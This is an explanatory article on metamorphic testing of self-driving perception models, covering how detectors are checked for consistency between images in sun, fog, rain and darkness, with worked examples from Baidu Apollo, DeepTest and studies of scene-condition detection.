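# Metamorphic testing of driving perception under changing weather and light

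## What is metamorphic testing, and why is it used on driving perception?

Metamorphic testing is a method of checking software when nobody has the correct answers. The tester runs a program on two inputs that are related in a known way and checks whether the two outputs agree as they should. Software engineers devised the method in the 1990s for ordinary programs such as search routines and equation solvers. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied it to self-driving cars, often to test perception models, which turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. The two inputs are often views of the same street in different conditions, such as sunshine and fog. If a model detects a parked van in sunshine, it should also detect the van in fog, as long as the van is still visible.

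### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle. For example, if a program computes sines to 100 significant figures, a tester checking its value for sin(1.234) needs the correct value to the same precision. The obvious source is another program, which may also be wrong.

A tester can find a fault in a sine program without knowing the correct value of sin(1.234), because sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x. The tester runs the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, then compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives an example of the same identity in degrees. If a program returns 0.8415 for 57.3° and 0.8402 for 180° − 57.3°, at least one of the two values is wrong.

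Agreement proves much less, because a program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the identity. It would also satisfy sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), the identities that *DeepRoad* (2018), an early work on testing self-driving models, uses to introduce the method.

Metamorphic testing goes back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998). Testers usually discard the tests that a program passes, but the paper uses them to create "next" tests, aimed at errors that the originals could have missed. One example is finding the shortest path through a large network. The answer is hard to confirm directly, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The distances from x to any stop on the path and from that stop to y must also add up to the total. In the paper's worked case, a program with one faulty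 line returned a plausible-looking distance of 34. Running the query backwards exposed the fault, and so did splitting it at a stop on the way.

### Relations, violations and false alarms

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's outputs should be related when its inputs are related in a given way. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, define it as a necessary property of the function the program is meant to compute, so a correct program satisfies it. The original input is called the source input and the related one is called the follow-up input. In a camera test, these are the source image and the follow-up image. A violation is a pair of outputs that breaks the relation. For vision models, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, write the relation as a condition M(x, x̃, f(x), f(x̃)) that must be true, where x is the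 source image, x̃ is its altered version and f is the model.

The condition need not be equality. If a shopper adds a filter to a product search, the new results should be a subset of the old ones. Chowdhury and D'Souza give a similar relation for synthetic fog: the detector may lose some of its original detections but should not add spurious objects.

By the formal definition, a violation always means a fault. In practice, a violation can be a false alarm, which does not come from an error in the system under test. For example, Adigun and colleagues flew two simulated drones along separate routes and back, and required the flight times in the two directions to match within 3 seconds. In one run the times differed by about 7 seconds because a drone was slow to register a waypoint. The cause seemed to be computer overload, so the researchers widened the tolerance to 10 seconds and saw no further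 violations. However, the wider tolerance would also miss a genuine delay of nine seconds.

### Comparing the outputs of perception models

The model's output determines what a metamorphic relation can compare. An image classifier gives one label for the whole image, or a probability for each possible label. An object detector gives a list of boxes, each with a class (car, person, truck) and usually a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pavement, to every pixel.

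Labels are easy to compare, since they match or they do not. Boxes are harder. Wang (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, points out that exact equality is too strict a criterion, because a box can drift slightly from one prediction to the next without any real change in what the detector has found. The usual remedy is intersection over union, the shared area of two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

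IoU = overlap / (area of box A + area of box B − overlap)

The value runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for boxes that coincide. In an example from *VerifIoU* (2024), boxes of area 6 and 9 share an area of 1, which gives 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07. A common threshold for treating two boxes as the same object is 0.5. This is stricter than it sounds, because two equal boxes fall to 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which is only 4 pixels for a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide.

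The tester uses the threshold to pair each box in the source output with a box of the same class in the follow-up output. An unpaired box marks an object that was detected in only one of the two images. Wang sorts failures into recognition failures (a missed or invented object), classification failures (a wrong label) and localization failures (a box much too large or too small). The comparison needs no human labels because it uses the output on the source image in their place. Wang's own test pasted an extra object into photographs and required all other detections to stay the same. It found 38,345 erroneous results across 292,206 images and eight detectors, and all the ones Wang inspected by hand were recognition failures.

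Segmentation outputs can also be compared strictly or tolerantly. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe a strict relation that requires every pixel to keep its class, which they consider too rigid for realistic conditions, and a looser one that computes intersection over union separately for each class. Either comparison requires the camera to be in the same place for both images. If it moved half a metre, boxes and regions would shift even if the model made no mistake.

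### Why labels for bad weather are scarce

Where labelled images exist, an ordinary accuracy test is simpler than metamorphic testing, but few exist for rain, fog, snow and night. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, found that only 345 images, about 3% of the segmentation part of the large driving dataset BDD100K, were taken at night. Their own dataset, also called ACDC, has 4,006 labelled images of fog, night, rain and snow. Each took 3.3 hours to label on average, or about 13,000 hours in all. The annotators could not label everything from the bad-weather image alone, so they first marked what they could identify with certainty, then used the video and a clear-weather picture of the same place to fill in more.

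The shortage limits what a conventional test can establish. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. Compared with clear weather, the detectors' accuracy scores fell by 50 to 63% at night, 19 to 35% in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The drop at night is large enough to take seriously, but the finer results are less reliable because the night images contained only 22 labelled trucks and the fog images only 23 labelled buses. All five detectors did at least as well on buses in fog as in clear weather, though fog presumably does not make buses easier to detect. The clear and foggy images came from different datasets and showed different streets, with different buses at different distances, so the scores reflect those differences as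 well as the weather.

A metamorphic test on two views of one scene removes most of that mixture and needs no labels. This matters for anyone who has to show that a car is safe within its operational design domain, the set of conditions (such as road type, speed, weather and light) in which its makers intend the driving system to work. If the domain includes light rain at dusk, the makers need evidence about that combination, and such combinations multiply much faster than anyone can label images of them.

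### Perception models and end-to-end models

Many studies labeled as perception testing tested end-to-end models, which take in camera images and output a steering angle or speed directly, without first producing a list of objects. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) distinguishes the two kinds of test and classifies DeepTest and DeepRoad, two of the best-known metamorphic tests in driving, as end-to-end. The relations in end-to-end tests concern steering. For example, one listed in the survey requires that the steering angle not change with the density or direction of fog.

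A steering angle is a single number, so a tester can infer little from it about what the model has recognised. A model could overlook a pedestrian on the pavement and still steer the same way. It could also turn the wheel two degrees further in the rain even though every car and kerb was just as visible, and the tester would have no bounding boxes to inspect for the cause. Violation rates for steering are therefore poor evidence about object detection, and vice versa.

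### Two tests of Baidu Apollo

Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, has a separate perception module, so outsiders can test its obstacle detection directly. Two such tests, one on lidar and one on camera images, are among the early uses of metamorphic testing on perception in a working driving system.

The testers based the lidar test, published in 2019, on Baidu's own specification for Apollo. Apollo uses a detailed map to discard every laser point outside the drivable area before a neural network looks for obstacles. Adding a few points outside that area should therefore not make any obstacle inside it disappear. The testers took 1,000 frames of recorded data and added 10 random points outside the drivable area of each, then repeated the experiment with 100 and with 1,000 points. The relation required every obstacle found in the source frame to also be found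 in the follow-up frame. For convenience, the testers compared only the number of obstacles and recorded a violation when it fell.

| Random points added | Violations in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition increased the total by less than 1%. In one case, adding ten points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. If anything, counting detected obstacles understates the problem, because a missed pedestrian and a falsely detected car cancel out. The test did not include Apollo's object tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might have made up for some of the missed detections. The testers reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018, and Baidu's perception team confirmed it on 19 March. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona,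 on 18 March, but the testers had no access to Uber's software, and their result does not explain that crash.

Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic testing harness for the Baidu Apollo perception-camera module*, divided each camera image into a zone with the detected obstacles and a zone without them, then brightened only the second zone. The module should still have detected the same obstacles. Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, reports that the test used more than 2,000 images, 20 ways of dividing them and 10 levels of brightness. The program that judged the results first compared the number of obstacles. If the numbers matched, it measured how similar the cropped images of the obstacles looked, rather than using intersection over union.

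Violations clustered where the edge of the brightened zone ran close to an obstacle, and in one pair the detector no longer detected a pedestrian. Violation rates were highest, mostly above 40%, when the bright zone lay above the obstacles and filled 61 to 65% of the image. Zhang had already singled out these layouts as prone to violations, so the rates do not show how often the camera module fails in general. The relation is also weaker than the one in the lidar test. Zhang derived it from the way the detector, a YOLO model, divides an image into a grid and makes predictions for each cell, but such a network also uses context well beyond the cell, and nothing in its design guarantees that distant pixels have no influence. It is still reasonable to require a detector to satisfy the relation.

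Zhang also tested a one-second sequence of frames. In each of the first four frames, the detector found four obstacles in the source image, but in the brightened versions it found three, three, five and three. Apollo treats an obstacle as lost after three consecutive frames without a detection, so errors like these can affect more than a single image if they involve the same object. In the next three frames, the detector found two, three and then five obstacles in the source images. Zhang excluded these frames from the comparison because a detector that is inconsistent on unaltered images provides no stable baseline.

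### What a difference between two weather views can mean

In both Apollo tests, the researchers made the follow-up input from the source input, so they knew exactly what they had changed. This is seldom possible with weather. Suppose a detector finds six cars in a sunny view of a street and four in a foggy one. It may have missed two visible cars, which is a model error. But the two cars may have driven away between the recordings, or, if software added the fog to the sunny picture, the software may have erased them. The cars may also still be there, hidden by fog so thick that the image holds no trace of them. The ACDC annotators regularly ran into this last case, and Sakaridis and colleagues describe whole regions of bad-weather images that even humans cannot make out.

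Only the first of these is a fault of the perception model. The lost visibility may still be dangerous for a car that doesn't slow down, but even a better detector couldn't find the two cars in that image. A count of violations combines all these cases unless the tester first establishes that the two images are a comparable pair, meaning that they meet the conditions under which the relation should hold.

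## When should two images of a scene give the same output?

A tester can write the requirements for a comparable pair into the metamorphic relation itself. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Datamorphic Testing*, give the typical form of such a relation:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R(x₁, …, xₙ, P(x₁), …, P(xₙ))

P is the program under test, and x₁ to xₙ are its inputs. V is the applicability condition, which concerns only the inputs. R is the correctness condition, which the outputs must satisfy whenever V is true. For the sine function, the relation is (x + y = π) ⇒ sin(x) = sin(y). If x and y don't add up to π, the relation doesn't constrain the outputs.

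For two images of a street, V might require that the camera stood in the same place and that the same objects were present and visible both times. R might require the detector to find the same objects in both images. When V is false, the outputs are no evidence about the detector. A simple test program would still record the pair as a pass, because "if V, then R" is true whenever V is false. It is better to count such pairs separately, because if 900 of 1,000 pairs are not comparable, only 100 test the detector.

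According to Zhu and colleagues, one of the main difficulties of metamorphic testing is finding inputs that have the required relation to each other. They solve this by making the follow-up input from the source input. For example, when testing a sine function, computing π − x from x always gives a valid pair. They tested four face recognition systems this way, using software to change the hair, glasses or other features in 200 portraits. To pass, a system had to give the original and the altered portrait a similarity score of at least 80 out of 100.

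V depends on what the system is for as well as on how the pair is constructed. Zhu and colleagues consider added glasses a reasonable test of face recognition in general but not of automated passport control, where travellers have to take their glasses off. In driving, V similarly depends on the operational design domain. If a car's makers exclude dense fog from it, a missed van in dense fog does not count against their claim. Using software to add fog to a sunny photograph also leaves one part of V unsettled, because the objects may no longer be visible.

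### Three uses of a detected scene condition

To judge visibility, the tester needs to know the weather and light in each image. A condition detector labels each image, for example as clear, rain, fog or night, but its mistakes carry over into the test.

The most cautious way to use the label is to compare only images taken in the same condition, such as two foggy views of one street. Visibility should then be roughly equal, so it is reasonable to expect equal outputs. But this test cannot show how fog affects the detector. If the detector misses grey cars in any fog, both outputs omit them and still match. The label can also be too coarse to ensure similar visibility, since "fog" may cover both 40 m and 400 m.

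A tester who wants to compare sun with fog can let the two labels determine R. The rules might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Source image | Follow-up image | What the detector must do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Clear day, another hour | Detect the same objects |
| Clear day | Light rain | Detect the same objects, with a looser match between boxes |
| Clear day | Fog, 50 m visibility | Detect every object within 50 m again and add none |
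| Fog, 50 m visibility | Fog, 50 m visibility | Detect the same objects within 50 m |
| Clear day | Fog that hides the road | No comparison |

In the last row, the tester uses the label to skip the comparison when too little is visible. This prevents false alarms, but a test that skips every difficult image will also find few faults. The tester should therefore report how many pairs the rule excluded.

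Many published relations don't require the object being detected to stay visible after the image is changed. *TigAug* (2025), a test of traffic light detectors, requires consistent detections under any change it makes to an image's weather or camera effects. This is reasonable in light haze, where a lit signal still stands out. But if the added fog hides the signal, the relation requires the detector to find something the image no longer shows.

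### Equality, tolerance, containment and ordering

The strictest choice of R is exact equality, which works for class labels but, as Wang points out, not for boxes. If a car's box is 60 pixels wide and 40 high, and it moves one pixel to the right in light rain, exact equality counts this as a violation, although the intersection over union of the two boxes is 2,360/2,440, or about 0.97.

*Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes V2XGen, a tool for testing perception systems that combine lidar data from several vehicles. V2XGen inserts cars into recorded scenes or deletes them, and the other detections should stay the same. Guo and colleagues call exact equality "too strict" and use a looser criterion based on average precision, a score that reflects both how many of the expected objects a detector finds and how many of its detections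 are correct. *TigAug* uses mean average precision for the same reason.

Average precision changes little when boxes shift slightly, but it combines all the objects into one score. In a crowded scene, the score can stay high even when the detector misses a car. Matching the boxes one by one between the two images shows which object the detector lost.

A tolerance for box positions does not help with objects that fog has hidden. Suppose a detector finds seven objects in a sunny view, at 10, 18, 25, 40, 60, 85 and 120 m. In a foggy view from the same camera position, with 50 m visibility, all seven objects are still there, but the detector finds only those at 10, 18 and 40 m. If R requires the same set of objects in both outputs, the tester records four losses, at 25, 60, 85 and 120 m, although the last three are beyond the visible range.

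Containment allows for such losses. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) illustrates containment with a program that looks for lesions in medical images. The program should find in the follow-up image everything it found in the source image. For fog, the direction is reversed, so the objects detected in fog should be a subset of those detected in sunshine, as in the relation that Chowdhury and D'Souza use for synthetic fog. The detector in the example satisfies this relation because it added nothing, but a detector that found nothing in fog would also satisfy it.

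The tester can close this gap by adding a lower limit based on visibility:

{sun detections within 50 m} ⊆ {fog detections} ⊆ {sun detections}

The left half requires the detector to keep the objects at 10, 18, 25 and 40 m. It lost the one at 25 m, so the tester records one violation.

An ordering relation fixes only the direction of a change. For example, the number of detections, or the detector's confidence in a particular car, should not rise as fog thickens. Such relations are useful when nobody knows how large the change should be. They are common in tests of driving behaviour. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), for instance, includes the rule that a car should slow down when sunshine turns to rain. For perception, ordering is a weak check. The detector passes when its count falls from seven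 to three, despite the loss at 25 m. Chowdhury and D'Souza mention a limit on the difference in confidence as an optional constraint, which would catch a sharp drop before the detector loses the object altogether.

| Relation applied to the fog example | Losses recorded |
|---|---|
| Same set of objects | 4 (at 25, 60, 85 and 120 m) |
| Fog detections contained in sun detections | 0 |
| No more detections in fog than in sun | 0 |
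| Objects within 50 m kept, none added | 1 (at 25 m) |

The single loss is much more worth investigating than the four, but it depends on the visibility figure. If the tester had set visibility at 20 m, there would have been no violations, and at 70 m there would have been two, at 25 and 60 m. Using one distance for the whole image is also a simplification, because fog hides a person in a grey coat sooner than a pair of headlights. The detection at 40 m suggests that the fog was not too thick at 25 m, but the nearer object may have been much paler or smaller.

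A violation also does not show which of the two outputs is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), which covers software that locates points on the human body, notes that the error may be in the output for the original image, the modified image or both. In the fog example, the detector may have mistaken a shadow for an object at 25 m in the sunny image and correctly found nothing there in the foggy one.

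Errors in the source output also complicate the rule against added detections. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a street photograph and ran the detector YOLO v4 on both versions. In the noisy version, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed in the original. Both additions break the rule, although only the traffic light is an error in the follow-up output.

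The same paper distinguishes outputs that should stay the same from outputs that should change in a known way. If someone edits an image to move a car to the left, the car's bounding box should move by the same amount but keep its size and class. Changing only the weather doesn't move any objects, so the boxes should stay in the same place, within the tolerance. A tester who compares two recordings from slightly different camera positions has to work out the expected shift first.

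### DeepTest's tolerance for steering angles

The best-known tolerance formula in this field applies to steering. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to test end-to-end models on road images to which they had added fog, rain, blur, rotation and other changes. They first considered requiring the same steering angle for both images. But a car can safely take slightly different angles on the same road, so they settled on a condition with some tolerance:

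(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human steering label for source image i, and θₜᵢ is the model's angle for the altered version. MSE_orig is the mean squared error of the model's angles against the human labels on the unaltered images, and λ sets how far the error on an altered image may exceed MSE_orig.

The formula therefore needs labels for the source images. It assumes that the human label for the sunny image is still correct in fog or rain and measures the model against that label, whereas a metamorphic relation normally compares the model's two outputs with each other. Reusing the label saves labelling the altered images, but the formula would not help a tester who has only unlabelled recordings.

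It also allows larger deviations for models that steer less accurately on ordinary images. Two of the three models had mean squared errors of 0.06 and 0.10. If these figures are on the same scale as the model outputs, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, then λ = 5 allows deviations of almost 14 degrees for the first model and almost 18 degrees for the second.

The number of violations depends heavily on λ:

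| λ | Violations in fog | Violations in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

Tian and colleagues used λ = 5 for their detailed results. At that setting, one model, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 violations in fog, so the total is weak evidence about steering models in general.

For some changes, the source label is clearly the wrong reference. If software rotates an image by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may change as well. The team therefore counted simple changes, such as rotation, blur or contrast, only when they met a second condition:

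|MSE_(trans,param) − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

The first term is the model's mean squared error on all images altered in the same way and to the same degree. The team set ε to 0.03, so they kept only changes that moved the average error by no more than that. They exempted rain and fog from this filter because they reasoned that the correct steering should be the same as in the original image. They also exempted combinations of several changes, where they could not filter out any single change.

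The filter uses the model's own errors to decide which tests are fair, so it can remove serious failures along with unfair tests. If a certain amount of blur makes a model steer badly on most images, the model's average error rises by more than ε, and the filter excludes every failure at that level of blur from the count.

At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest produced 6,339 reports of erroneous behaviour. The authors checked the reports by hand and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false alarms because the steering was safe, including 34 in fog and 23 in rain. They describe the check as subjective and approximate, and they were judging the output of their own tool. Even if 2% is about right, it cannot be applied to object detection. Correct steering may require only the nearest stretch of road to be visible, whereas a relation between detected objects requires all of them to be visible.

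### Inferring the applicability condition from violations

Instead of deciding in advance where a relation applies, a tester can run it on many inputs and see where it holds. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations*, call their version of this MetaTrimmer. It has three steps:

1. Generate random test data.
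2. Alter the data as each relation prescribes, run the program on both versions and log which pairs violate the relation.
3. Inspect the log by hand to find the inputs for which the relation holds.

If every pair violates a relation, the tester concludes that the relation does not apply to the program, and if no pair violates it, the tester concludes that it does. If only some pairs violate it, the tester looks for what the violating inputs have in common and excludes them.

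The researchers tried the method on 25 short Python functions, such as sum, average and maximum, with six relations. In one relation, multiplying every number in a list by a positive constant should make the result rise or stay the same. The sum function always satisfied this relation on lists of whole numbers from 1 to 50. When the range was −15 to 15, it did so only 46% of the time, because doubling a negative total makes it smaller. The function is correct, but the relation needs the condition that the total is not negative, which is easy to discover from the violations.

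The method's results depend on the test data. Under another relation, adding a positive constant to every number in a list should not lower a function's result. A function that counts zeros never violated this relation on lists of numbers from 1 to 50, and the researchers included it among three functions that earlier work had labelled wrongly. But those lists contained no zeros, so adding a constant could not lower the count. On lists of numbers from −15 to 15, the function violated the relation in 16% of cases. Similarly, testing on a driving dataset without dense fog could make a relation appear to hold in all fog.

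MetaTrimmer's idea could easily be applied to weather images, although no published experiment described here does so. The tester would run a detector on thousands of pairs of sunny and foggy images and plot the lost objects by distance. If nearly all the losses lay beyond 50 m, the tester could limit the relation to objects within 50 m.

A real fault produces a pattern too, which a tester could mistake for a limit on the relation. Suppose the detector in the fog example often misses objects beyond 20 m, although people can see them clearly up to 50 m. A tester could infer from the log that the relation holds only up to 20 m, and the missed object at 25 m would no longer count as a failure. If the detector found nothing at all in fog, it would lose objects in every pair, and a tester who followed the rule for relations that always fail would discard the relation altogether. DeepTest's filter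 has the same weakness, since it too uses the behaviour of the model under test to judge whether a test is fair.

Duque-Torres and Pfahl (2023), in *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline*, acknowledge that distinguishing real faults from relations that do not apply is still largely manual. They plan to insert small faults into programs and check whether the restricted relations still expose them. This would show whether the restrictions are too loose to catch new faults, but it would not reveal a fault that was already present when the tester derived the restrictions, because they may exclude the inputs that expose it.

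MetaTrimmer's manual inspection offers some protection, because a careful inspector would notice that the car at 25 m is plainly visible. Testers can therefore use the pattern of violations to decide where to look, but they should base the limit on something other than the detector under test, such as a visibility sensor or human viewers.

### Using human vision as the limit

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image should not affect a model's decision if it does not affect a person's. They contrast this with earlier metamorphic tests, which allowed changes of any strength without checking whether people could still recognise the object. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, V is true as long as the change stays within the range that people tolerate.

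To measure that range, Hu and colleagues use a score for visual change:

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives in the altered image. Δᵥ is 0 if people cannot notice the change or if it improves the image, and it approaches 1 as the change destroys the information. Δᵥ is a better measure of the change than a setting such as "brightness plus 50", because the same setting can make a dark image clearer and a bright one harder to read.

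About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, to find the value of Δᵥ at which human performance fell significantly. For artificial frost on ImageNet photographs, accuracy did not fall significantly until Δᵥ passed 0.84, and people's answers for the original and altered images stayed consistent up to 0.91.

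These thresholds lead to an accuracy requirement, which needs labelled images, and a consistency requirement, which does not. To be consistent, a model must keep its original answer across the whole human range at least as often as it does under the smallest changes. The requirement is on the rate, so a single changed answer does not break it.

None of the 13 image classifiers in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came very close. Under frost, the widely used classifier ResNet-50 kept 99.11% of its answers, against a required 99.2%. The task was only to tell cars from other things, which makes high scores easier to reach. Models can also rank differently on the two requirements. Of seven classifiers tested on small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, one came second for accuracy under JPEG compression and last for consistency.

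*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that found a clearer gap between models and people. It had 7,718 people sort images into 16 categories and tested 14 kinds of change at every strength from none to complete distortion. No model matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency, though a few did slightly better than people at particular strengths. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. The result still suggests that the human limit is strict enough to expose faults, unlike a limit the tester derives from the model's own failures.

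Neither study shows where the limit lies for driving in fog. Both tested image classification rather than object detection, and neither included fog, rain or falling snow. The thresholds also depend on the kind of image. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on CIFAR-10 images. Finally, Δᵥ is a single number for the whole image, whereas fog can hide a car at 85 m while barely affecting one at 10 m.

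How long people look at an image also matters. Hu and colleagues consider a 200-millisecond glance a fair comparison with a neural network, but the annotators of the ACDC dataset could study an image for as long as they liked and would make out more. The longer look sets a stricter requirement. There is a good argument for using it when a car has to react to a pedestrian, because the car can still hit an object that is visible only on close inspection.

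For object detection, the tester could apply the idea to each object separately. In the fog example, several people would look at the foggy image without seeing the sunny one and mark every object they could see. If most of them marked the object at 25 m, the tester would keep the violation. If none did, the tester would drop it, even though the object was well within 50 m. The tester might also add a lorry at 60 m with its lights on to the list of objects that the detector has to find. This requires some of the human work that metamorphic testing is meant to avoid, but marking visible objects takes much less time than drawing exact boxes, and a sample of images may be enough to set the limits. The human limit is only a minimum, so a detector that finds the car at 85 m when no person can see it is still correct, as long as the car is really there.

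## How can the scene condition be detected, and what do detection errors cost?

The simplest way to find out the weather and light in an image is to look them up in records made during the drive. If the records are missing or too coarse, the tester can estimate the condition from the image itself. The tester can measure properties such as brightness and contrast, compare the image with others taken in known conditions, or question a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Light rain at dusk is a good case for comparing these methods because it combines two conditions that both vary by degree.

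### Recorded metadata

Many driving datasets include metadata about when, where and in what conditions the car recorded each image. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes 100,000 images from 14 European countries, each with a timestamp, the position, the weather, the road type and the sun's elevation.

A tester can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and place alone and use it as a graded measure of daylight. Civil twilight lasts until the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, so a tester could, for example, compare dusk images only if the sun's elevation differs by less than 2 degrees between them. Elevation doesn't account for clouds or street lamps, which also affect how much light the camera captures.

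Weather is harder to look up because it changes over short distances. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) matched 21,653 images from 45 roadside camera sites in New York State to forecast data by time and location. A forecast covers a whole area, so it may give light rain for a road where the shower has already passed. The study therefore had people label the road surface in each image. For dark or distant views, the labellers used slight changes in pavement darkness and weather observations.

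In other datasets, the weather record is a human judgement of the image. *BDD100K* (2018), which introduced the dataset of that name, describes tags for six kinds of weather, three times of day and six types of scene. At dusk, light rain and a cloudburst would get the same tags, "rainy" and "dawn/dusk". In the paper, a network trained to predict the tags averaged only about 50 to 60% accuracy on weather and scene type. The network is old, but some of the errors probably come from the tags, since people can disagree about whether a sky is partly cloudy or overcast.

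Separate tags for weather and time of day can at least record a mixture of the two. *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that few datasets label every attribute, which complicates training a detector to produce these tags. A weather classifier and a time-of-day classifier can be trained on different datasets, but if the weather dataset contains mostly daytime images, it will include few examples of rain at dusk.

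### Measured image properties

A program can calculate an image's brightness as the average of its pixel values, which range from 0 for black to 255 for white. It can calculate contrast from how widely the values vary, and blur from how sharp the edges are. A simple classifier can then turn these numbers into a weather label. Researchers have done this since at least 2008, according to the review in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026).

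These numbers suit conditions that change gradually, such as dusk, when brightness falls smoothly. However, the same value can have several causes. An image may be dark because of dusk, a tunnel or a short exposure, and its contrast may be low because of fog, an overcast sky or a dirty lens. In light rain at dusk, the numbers would show that the image is dim and soft but not why. They also describe the whole image, so they don't measure how visible a particular car is.

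Ouattara and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise such patterns of light, colour and texture directly. Their label scheme is the most detailed of those discussed here. The networks output 12 attributes, including weather type, intensity, visibility, road surface and light. The weather types include "fog + rain" and "fog + snow", and the light attribute has separate values for sunset and sunrise. The networks could therefore label light rain at dusk as low-intensity rain, at sunset, on a wet road.

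The best network had an average F1 score of 0.99 on the team's own test images. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases the network finds, and a perfect score is 1. But all 227 videos in the dataset supplied both training and test images. The training images from a video were on average 63 frames apart, about two seconds at 30 frames per second, so most test images were taken close in time to a training image. On three outside datasets, the same network scored 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98 for weather type alone.

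The outside scores are a better guide to performance on new streets, though part of the drop comes from differences in labelling. For example, one outside dataset uses "fog" for images the team would label "fog + rain". The team had no outside data for testing intensity, which matters most for light rain. Three people labelled each image and the majority decided, but Ouattara and colleagues call intensity "highly subjective", with no clear boundary between average and high. They also suspect the networks use cues such as umbrellas and winter coats, which would mislead a detector when people keep their umbrellas up after the rain has stopped.

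### Distance from known images

Another approach is to collect images from familiar conditions and measure how far a new image is from them. The usual method is to pass each image through a neural network trained for another purpose and compare the features it computes. Comparing pixels directly works poorly because two images of sunny streets can differ in almost every pixel.

*DeepRoad* included an early detector of this kind in 2018, alongside a generator that adds rain and snow to sunny images. The detector was an input validator, meant to stop a steering model from acting on images unlike those it had learned from. It worked in four steps:

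1. Shrink each image to 120 by 90 pixels and pass it through VGG, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. One layer supplies features for the content of the image, and correlations between the features of another layer describe its texture.
2. Reduce these features to three numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most.
3. Measure the distance from the new image to each of 600 randomly chosen training images, and average the 100 smallest distances.
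4. Reject the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

The quantity compared with the threshold is

d(i) = (1/100) · Σₖ ‖h(i) − h(jₖ)‖

where h(i) is the position of the new image in the three-dimensional space, and j₁ to j₁₀₀ are the 100 nearest training images. At a threshold of 2.5, the validator rejected 100% of rainy, 85% of snowy and 21% of sunny images.

The experiment cannot show how much of this separation comes from the weather. The rainy and snowy images came from YouTube videos, while the sunny ones came from the online school Udacity, which also supplied the training images. The two sources differed in camera, place and probably video compression, and any of these can change an image's features. The principal component analysis may have amplified the difference, because it used the training images and the new images together, so its three directions would capture whatever set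 the two groups apart. Sunny images from YouTube would have been a useful control, because if the validator had rejected most of those too, it would have been detecting the source.

The rain and snow were also extreme ("hard rain" and "heavy snow"), so the result doesn't show how well the method handles drizzle. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested newer versions of the method on milder conditions. They took features from large pretrained vision models, estimated the density of familiar images across the feature space, and counted an image in a sparse region as unfamiliar. The familiar images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and from the clear-weather part of ACDC. Since ACDC also supplied bad-weather images, a difference between datasets is a less likely explanation for the results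 than it was for *DeepRoad*.

Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. One of the best combinations used features from a model called Grounding DINO:

| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Night (ACDC) | 2% |
| Snow (ACDC) | 4% |
| Fog (ACDC) | 8% |
| Rain (ACDC) | 35% |
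| Dense synthetic fog | 0% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% |

The detector missed about a third of the images with rain or light fog. A consistency check is most useful in these conditions because most objects are still visible.

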